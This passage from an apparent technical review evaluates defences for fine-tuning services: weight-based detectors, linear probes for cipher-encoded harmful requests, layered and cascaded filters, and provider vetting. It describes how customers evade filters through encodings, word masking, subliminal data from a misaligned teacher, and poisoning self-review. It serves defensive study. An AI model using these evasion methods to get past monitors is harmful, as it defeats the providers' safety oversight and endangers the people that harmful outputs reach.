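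The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its summary that the 1% result holds for four model families. Tests on the other three models used higher shares of harmful data, and the AUROC for one of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, was about 0.82 at 5%. No model had more than 2 billion parameters.

CANARY also scored lower, between 0.82 and 0.86, when Parekh trained Qwen with a small LoRA adapter. Parekh argues that small adapters limit the damage as well as the signal. A fine-tuning service that uses LoRA has little reason to rely on that limit, because even harmless data weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs.

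Parekh's tests compared contaminated models with clean models trained on data from the same field. A provider that receives a new customer's dataset has no clean version of it. A clean model from another field may be a poor substitute, because harmless fine-tuning on legal and medical data may change a model's internal states by different amounts.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CANARY on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.73. These results may understate CANARY's performance somewhat, because Bao, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Another competing method scored 0.15 in one test, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that not every method ran under suitable conditions.

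The rival method, TRACE, reads only the changes in the model's weights. The provider first trains reference copies of the base model on compliance with harmful requests, on refusals, and on ordinary tasks. It averages the weight changes into a harmful reference C and a harmless reference N, then finds the non-negative amounts a and b that best fit

weight change of the new model ≈ aC + bN

score = a / (a + b)

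If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.25. Ranking 760 fine-tuned models by score gave almost the same order as ranking them by the harmful share of their training data. When the harmful requests stayed the same but the answers were replaced with refusals, the score stayed low, so the score reflects what the model learned to do with the requests. TRACE's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in the tests where CANARY's was between 0.66 and 0.73.

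Bao and colleagues found that four to eight reference copies of each kind were enough, so TRACE takes far less preparation than introspection adapters. But the harmless reference includes ordinary conversations, so TRACE might count damage from data like Alpaca as harmless. The score also depends more on the harmful share of the data than on the number of harmful samples. Quadrupling the dataset while holding the share and the number of training steps constant changed the score by less than 0.02 on average, so the score may understate the extra damage that larger datasets did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

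### Probes for models in use

After release, a provider can check individual requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for models trained to answer encoded harmful requests. An ordinary text filter misses these requests because the encoded text looks harmless or meaningless. But the model has to decode a request to answer it, so the request's meaning should be detectable in the model's internal state.

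A linear probe reads this state at the last token and computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the internal state, a list of several thousand numbers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. With only two numbers, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum in the exponent is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The provider chooses a threshold for blocking requests and perhaps a lower one for human review.

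Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on each dataset. They then trained a single probe on the internal states of eight of the resulting models, four fine-tuned on ordinary tasks and four on encodings. They tested the probe on new requests, other ordinary tasks, and three encodings that were not in its training data. Two of those encodings belonged to families represented in the training data, and the third belonged to a new family.

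They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation tool, with a version of Claude Sonnet acting as an outside reviewer, and with self-review, in which the fine-tuned model judged requests itself. They instructed both reviewers to look out for encoded messages. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first two columns combine several datasets and give each method's lowest result.

| Method | Ordinary tasks | Encodings in the probe's training | Unseen, familiar family (A) | Unseen, familiar family (B) | Unseen, new family |
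|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 65.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Outside model | 83.0 | 45.8 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 100.0 |
| Self-review | 86.0 | 87.4 | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| Probe | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The paper describes the probe's accuracy as over 99%, which is true for six of the seven encodings. Both reviewers beat the probe on two of the three unseen encodings. The probe's advantage is consistency, since its worst result was 96.8%, while the outside model missed more than half of the harmful requests in one encoding. Self-review is also vulnerable because the reviewer was trained on the customer's data, and a malicious customer could include samples that teach it to approve harmful requests.

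The tests on ordinary tasks included openly harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so their figures are not false positive rates. Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false positive rate as low to moderate, depending on the threshold. They didn't test harmless requests to models that had learned an encoding. A provider would have to measure the false positive rate on its own customers' requests, including harmless requests to models that have learned an encoding.

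The probe did poorly on unseen encodings when trained only on plain text, but adding examples from a single family of encodings improved it greatly. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar improvement from changing the model instead of the probe. A different kind of probe had an AUROC of about 0.60 on encoded text before the model learned the encoding and up to 0.99 afterwards. This supports the idea that probes detect the meaning of text once the model has decoded it.

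Information about harm also seems to be spread widely through the model's internal state. After fitting one probe, Youstra and colleagues removed the direction it relied on and fitted another to what was left. They repeated this 500 times, and the first 100 probes were almost perfectly accurate. Other probes might therefore still detect a request that was hidden from one, but a provider that runs only one probe could miss the request.

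Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against customers who train a model specifically to evade it, or against covert signals of the kind Davies and colleagues studied. The new family of encodings also works on a similar principle to some of those in the probe's training, so the probe's success on it is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. The researchers dropped two more complex encodings because the model couldn't give harmful answers in them after training, but more capable models may be able to. Llama-3.1-8B couldn't reason well enough in encoded text for the attack to work, while the 70B model could, so the risk probably grows as models improve.

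### How well probes hold up in practice

Probes take very little compute because they reuse internal states the model calculates anyway. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), companies already use them to monitor for misuse. The study trained 768 probes and found that small numerical differences caused by batch size or precision did not harm the probes that read the user's prompt.

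Spelling mistakes are a bigger problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo changes the internal state sharply at the affected token and much less at later ones. A probe that reads a single token, as the one in CIFR does, can therefore lose accuracy. The loss was only 0.6 percentage points when the probe read the state at a short piece of text added after the user's message, compared with 3.7 points when the probe was trained on text with typos. The user doesn't see the added text.

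*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's work on misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks, found that probes complement text classifiers, but that both are still less reliable when requests differ from their training data. Fine-tuning also alters the internal states that the probe reads. A provider could therefore test the probe on known harmful and harmless requests before releasing each new model, and retrain it if its accuracy has fallen.

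## How the stages work together

A provider that runs several checks has to decide what happens when they disagree. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute examines everything and passes only suspicious items to one that uses more, so a job fails only if every check in the chain flags it. In a set of independent layers, any check can stop a job on its own. The layers may still make related mistakes, and most of the benefit of using them depends on how closely related those mistakes are.

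### How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose check i misses a share mᵢ of harmful jobs and wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless ones. If the mistakes of three checks are unrelated, then

layers: misses = m₁m₂m₃, false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

cascade: misses = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃), false positive rate = f₁f₂f₃

The table applies these formulas to checks that each miss 20% of harmful jobs and flag 1% of harmless ones.

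| Arrangement | Mistakes | Harmful jobs missed | Harmless jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 20% | 1% |
| Three layers | Unrelated | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Cascade of three | Unrelated | 48.8% | 0.0001% |
| Three layers or a cascade | Identical | 20% | 1% |

The layers can also all miss the same harmful jobs but flag different harmless ones. Three layers would then miss 20% of harmful jobs and flag 3% of harmless ones, which is worse than using one check alone.

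Real checks usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a provider runs two checks on the same 100 harmful jobs. Each misses 20, and 12 of those are the same jobs. As layers, the two checks miss 12%, three times the 4% expected from unrelated mistakes. In general,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. In this example ρ is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

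Extra layers don't help with harmful jobs that none of them can recognize. If 10% of harmful jobs are of this kind and each layer misses 20% of all harmful jobs, three layers together miss 10.1%, and adding more can't bring that below 10%.

The provider cannot tell from the separate detection rates how often the checks miss the same jobs, so it has to run every check on the same set of harmful jobs and count those that pass all of them. To show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.8%, it would need to test about 375 varied harmful jobs and miss none, whereas Egler and colleagues had eight harmful models.

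### Why checks make the same mistakes

Two guard models trained on the same labelled examples will probably have the same gaps. Guards from different companies can share weaknesses too. All five guards in the *LongGuard* table detected less as the surrounding text grew longer, so adding a second guard would help less with long samples than its overall detection rate suggests.

Different checks can rely on the same cues. If a word list and a guard model both react to alarming words, one rewording can defeat both. Masking such words helped harmful samples get past filters built on models from two companies.

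A third cause is having a model review the data it will be fine-tuned on. If the model doesn't recognize a kind of harm in an upload, it may also be poorly trained to refuse that harm, so the filter would be weakest where it is most needed. Li, Wang and Li inferred, without inside access, that one provider's service used the same model for both roles.

Checks that use different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues' gradient scores caught implicit harmful data that a text-based guard often missed. But such checks can still miss the same problem. The number lists from a misaligned teacher look harmless to a reader, and the model trained on them also did well on a standard safety test.

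Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training. These findings are a reason to defend several phases, but they do not show that any particular combination works. Their survey lists combining defences across phases as an open problem.

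Earlier checks also change the mix of jobs that reaches a later check, because they remove the easy cases. The 56.2% detection rate of Egler and colleagues' auditing agent already reflects this, since they chose eight attacks that got past existing defences. A moderation filter in front of the agent would therefore add little against those attacks, but it would raise the detection rate across all harmful uploads if many of them are openly harmful.

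Malicious customers look for data that passes every check, so a provider that measures the overlap on accidentally harmful uploads will underestimate it.

### Passing evidence from one stage to the next

Stages in layers and cascades pass on only a verdict or an item to check again, whereas an auditing agent can use what it finds in one stage to design the next. Egler and colleagues found that, at a 1% false positive rate, an agent with only the training data detected 23.1% of harmful jobs and one with only the standard benchmark detected 19.4%. If their errors were independent, using the two as layers would detect 38% at a false positive rate of about 2%.

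A single agent that could read the data and tailor the benchmark to it had a detection rate of 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate. The agent could also question the models freely, so the comparison isn't exact, and the rates come from only a few harmless datasets. Still, a provider is probably wasting useful evidence if it discards its data filter's findings before testing the model.

### A word list as the first stage

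A cascade makes a word list more useful, because a false alarm costs only the time of the next check. A miss is still final, since no later check receives the item. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a cascade of this kind for pretraining data, the huge body of general text from which a model first learns. They wanted to keep the model ignorant of biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Their filter worked as follows:

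1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics and then checked that each term was relevant by itself. After further selection, the list had 6,178 terms.
2. A program searched every document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. About 91% of documents passed without further review.
3. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, scored the rest. The program removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being unwanted.

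Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The classifier's work on the main body of pretraining data accounted for about 0.2%. If it had processed every document, that figure would have been roughly 2.6%, assuming documents of similar length.

In tests, the word list caught 98% of unwanted documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test set were unwanted, and 44% in another. Those figures probably understate the list's precision on ordinary text, because many of the harmless test documents were biology papers. The 98% may be too high, because the unwanted papers came from the same collection that supplied the terms. O'Brien and colleagues also drew their web examples from documents the list had already flagged, so unwanted web pages without the listed terms had little chance of entering the test.

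O'Brien and colleagues tested the classifier's contribution during the last 50 billion of the 550 billion pretraining tokens. The word list flagged 9.36% of the documents in this part, and the classifier cleared almost half of those flagged documents. The table shows the resulting models' percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted topics. Guessing would give 25%, and the last column covers questions that are harder to answer by elimination.

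| Filter | All questions | Harder to guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| Word list throughout | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Word list, with the classifier in the last part | 41.2 | 33.9 |

The classifier kept many documents from being removed without clearly weakening the filter. O'Brien and colleagues also tried using the classifier throughout pretraining. In general, the second stage reduced false alarms and increased misses, as expected in a cascade. Using the list alone lowered average general-knowledge scores by less than one percentage point, so adding the classifier could recover little.

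A fine-tuning service has less need for this arrangement. The main body of pretraining data contained 410 million documents, whereas a guard model can check a customer's 1,000 samples in minutes. Word lists also suit pretraining data better, because the people who wrote those web pages weren't trying to get past the filter, and technical names of viruses and laboratory methods are harder to replace than the words in a threatening letter. A provider can still use a word list to send samples for closer review or to catch careless customers' mistakes, but it shouldn't clear a sample just because it contains no listed words. If the provider uses a list to save computing, it can also send a random share of the unflagged samples to the guard model to estimate how many harmful ones the list misses.

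Filtering pretraining data could add another layer of defence before customers fine-tune the model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics. Fine-tuning might remove such a model's refusals without giving it the missing knowledge. But this works only for specialised knowledge that the provider can leave out. It can't prevent a model from writing threatening letters, for example, because that takes the same general skills as writing a firm business letter.

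The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing, offered some protection in that case. But none of their defences withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. Two defences that each block one kind of attack may both fail when someone combines the attacks.

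### What providers document

OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning describes a safety test that the company runs after training, covering 13 categories that include hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category acts as a separate layer with its own threshold. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. If a safe model had a 0.1% chance of failing each category by accident, and the failures were independent, about 1.3% of safe models would fail the test.

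Customers report that OpenAI also rejects files before training, though the guide doesn't describe a check on the training data. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model that an earlier job produced, and it offers saved copies from the last three passes through the data as usable models. A provider that offers these options has to test every copy it releases.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from 2025, describes two checks for fine-tuning OpenAI models on Azure. The first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. The second simulates conversations with the trained model and blocks its release if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds. They don't pay for a job that fails either check.

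Both layers use the same four categories, so they are likely to miss some of the same things. For example, a dataset that teaches a model to write scam letters could fall outside all four, and so could the model's answers. Microsoft's description names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so newer models may have different checks.

### Which services still accept jobs

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is almost closed. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has accepted jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains one of them just before the January 6 deadline will normally have about a week to use it.

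The same models will last longer on Microsoft's service. According to a retirement schedule Microsoft published in 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. Under that schedule, new customers lost access to training in October 2026, when the base models retired. Microsoft's *AI on Azure* still presented fine-tuning as a current option on October 30, 2026.

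Microsoft added fine-tuning for the open models Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B in late 2025. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, with restricted access. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of grading the model's answers instead of supplying the answers. A filter that checks pairs of requests and answers would have no answers to review, so the provider would need to examine the grading rule.

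Google Cloud and AWS also offer tuning. Among the smaller services, Databricks' *Tutorial* says the company has ended its Foundation Model Fine-tuning product and now recommends a general service for running training code. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service for training open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, in which customers write the training program and own the model. If customers can take the weights away, the provider can no longer check the model in use, so a test before release is its last chance to intervene.

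### When most alarms are false

Harmful jobs are probably rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful and the provider audits all 10,000 with Egler and colleagues' agent, at a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The agent would catch about 6 harmful jobs and miss about 4. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

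The general formula is

P(harmful | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The table keeps d and f the same and changes only π.

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

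When about 175 in 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, half of the flagged jobs are harmful. A provider doesn't know in advance what share of jobs is harmful, and can estimate that share only roughly from the jobs it catches.

A cascade can reduce the false alarms. If a second check confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 5 harmful jobs and 10 harmless ones would still be flagged. Running the same agent again would probably help less, because some of its false alarms, such as those about the model trained on protein data, recur for the same reason.

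If an alarm turns out to come from harmless data that weakened the model's refusals, the provider could retrain the model with added safety examples or release it with closer monitoring. Rejection makes more sense when the evidence points to deliberate misuse.

### Human review and appeals

If a person needs half an hour to review an alarm, the 106 alarms in the example take 53 hours, or more than nine hours for each harmful job found. Someone who reads Alpaca will find nothing wrong with it, so the reviewer should also see the original and new models' answers to the same harmful requests, side by side. The auditing agent's report can supply these answers, but a reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion first may simply agree with it, so the provider could show the answers first and the agent's score afterwards.

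Appeals matter because a check can repeatedly be wrong about the same customer. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer said that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed the safety test. So had a model retrained on an older dataset that had passed before with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe even though its public moderation model had flagged none of the entries at a threshold of 0.001. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar case, though the moderation tool had flagged a few samples.

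These are the customers' own accounts, and some of the rejections may have been correct. But a customer who learns only that a file is unsafe can't correct an honest mistake or make a useful appeal. More detail would help with both, though it would also help a malicious customer learn what the filter misses. Naming the failed categories, as OpenAI does for its model test and Microsoft does for both of its checks, is a compromise. When a customer appeals, the provider could give the full evidence to a human reviewer but not to the customer.

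A provider can also guard against the first complaint by running the new version of a check on a fixed collection of harmless datasets and models before deploying it. If models that used to pass now fail, the provider can investigate before customers are affected.

### Vetting customers and tracing data

Customer vetting can make alarms more accurate even if the check itself doesn't change. Suppose established customers submit 9,000 of the 10,000 jobs, one of them harmful, and new customers submit the other 1,000, nine of them harmful. If the provider audits only the new customers, it gets about 5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Auditing everyone would add about half a correct alarm on average and 90 false ones.

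The weakness of this approach is that vetting assesses a customer's intentions more than their data. Reputable companies can submit harmful data by accident, and someone may steal an established customer's account. The provider should therefore keep the basic safety test for everyone and use vetting to decide who gets the more expensive audit.

A record of each customer's failed jobs would also help. If an audit detects 56.2% of harmful jobs and its results are independent across jobs, a customer who submits four harmful jobs has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Microsoft's policy of not charging for failed jobs is fair to honest customers, but it makes repeated attempts cheaper. After several failures, a provider could audit the customer's next job more thoroughly or have a person review the account.

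Data provenance is a record of where the samples came from and what has happened to them since. It can alert a provider to risks that are hard to find in the text. If another model wrote the samples, the provider would want to know which one, because subliminal learning works mainly between models with the same starting point. If the samples are customer-service logs, the provider can ask whether anyone removed abusive messages. A malicious customer can lie about provenance, just as they can about a model's purpose.

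When customers can train a model more than once, small increases in harmful answers can add up. Suppose a provider compares each new version with the previous one and allows the rate of harmful answers to rise by up to 5 percentage points. Five fine-tuning jobs that each add 4 points would all pass, although together they add 20. The provider can prevent this by comparing every version with the original model.

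### Privacy and cost

Thorough review can conflict with promises about privacy. Microsoft says it runs its evaluations in private workspaces for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service. It says it doesn't store training data for these evaluations and keeps only the verdict on whether the model is fit for release. For some other models on its platform, Microsoft promises that the fine-tuned model is for the customer's use alone and that the customer can delete it at any time.

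If the provider stores only the verdict, it can count a customer's failures, but a human reviewer has nothing to examine. The provider also can't recheck old uploads when researchers discover a new kind of harmful data. It could ask for permission to inspect the data only when a customer appeals, and keep a copy until the appeal is over. If the customer refuses, the provider can still test the model with its own requests, which reveals less about the customer's data.

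Rejecting a job before training saves the whole cost of the run, which is a reason to screen the data first, even though the test after training catches harm that screening can't. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per job. At that price, a provider that doesn't bill for failed jobs would lose $12,000 in charges from 100 false alarms after training.

Audits themselves can form a cascade. A simple audit costs about $1, so auditing 10,000 jobs would cost about $10,000. Pooling ten audits for every job would cost at least $100,000, but pooling them only for the 106 flagged jobs would add little more than $1,000. These figures assume that the simple audit is as accurate as the agent in the example, which used more tools and would cost more than $1 per job. The pooled audits couldn't catch the four harmful jobs that the first audit missed. To catch some of those, the provider could lower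 the first audit's threshold and use the pooled audits to filter out the extra false alarms.
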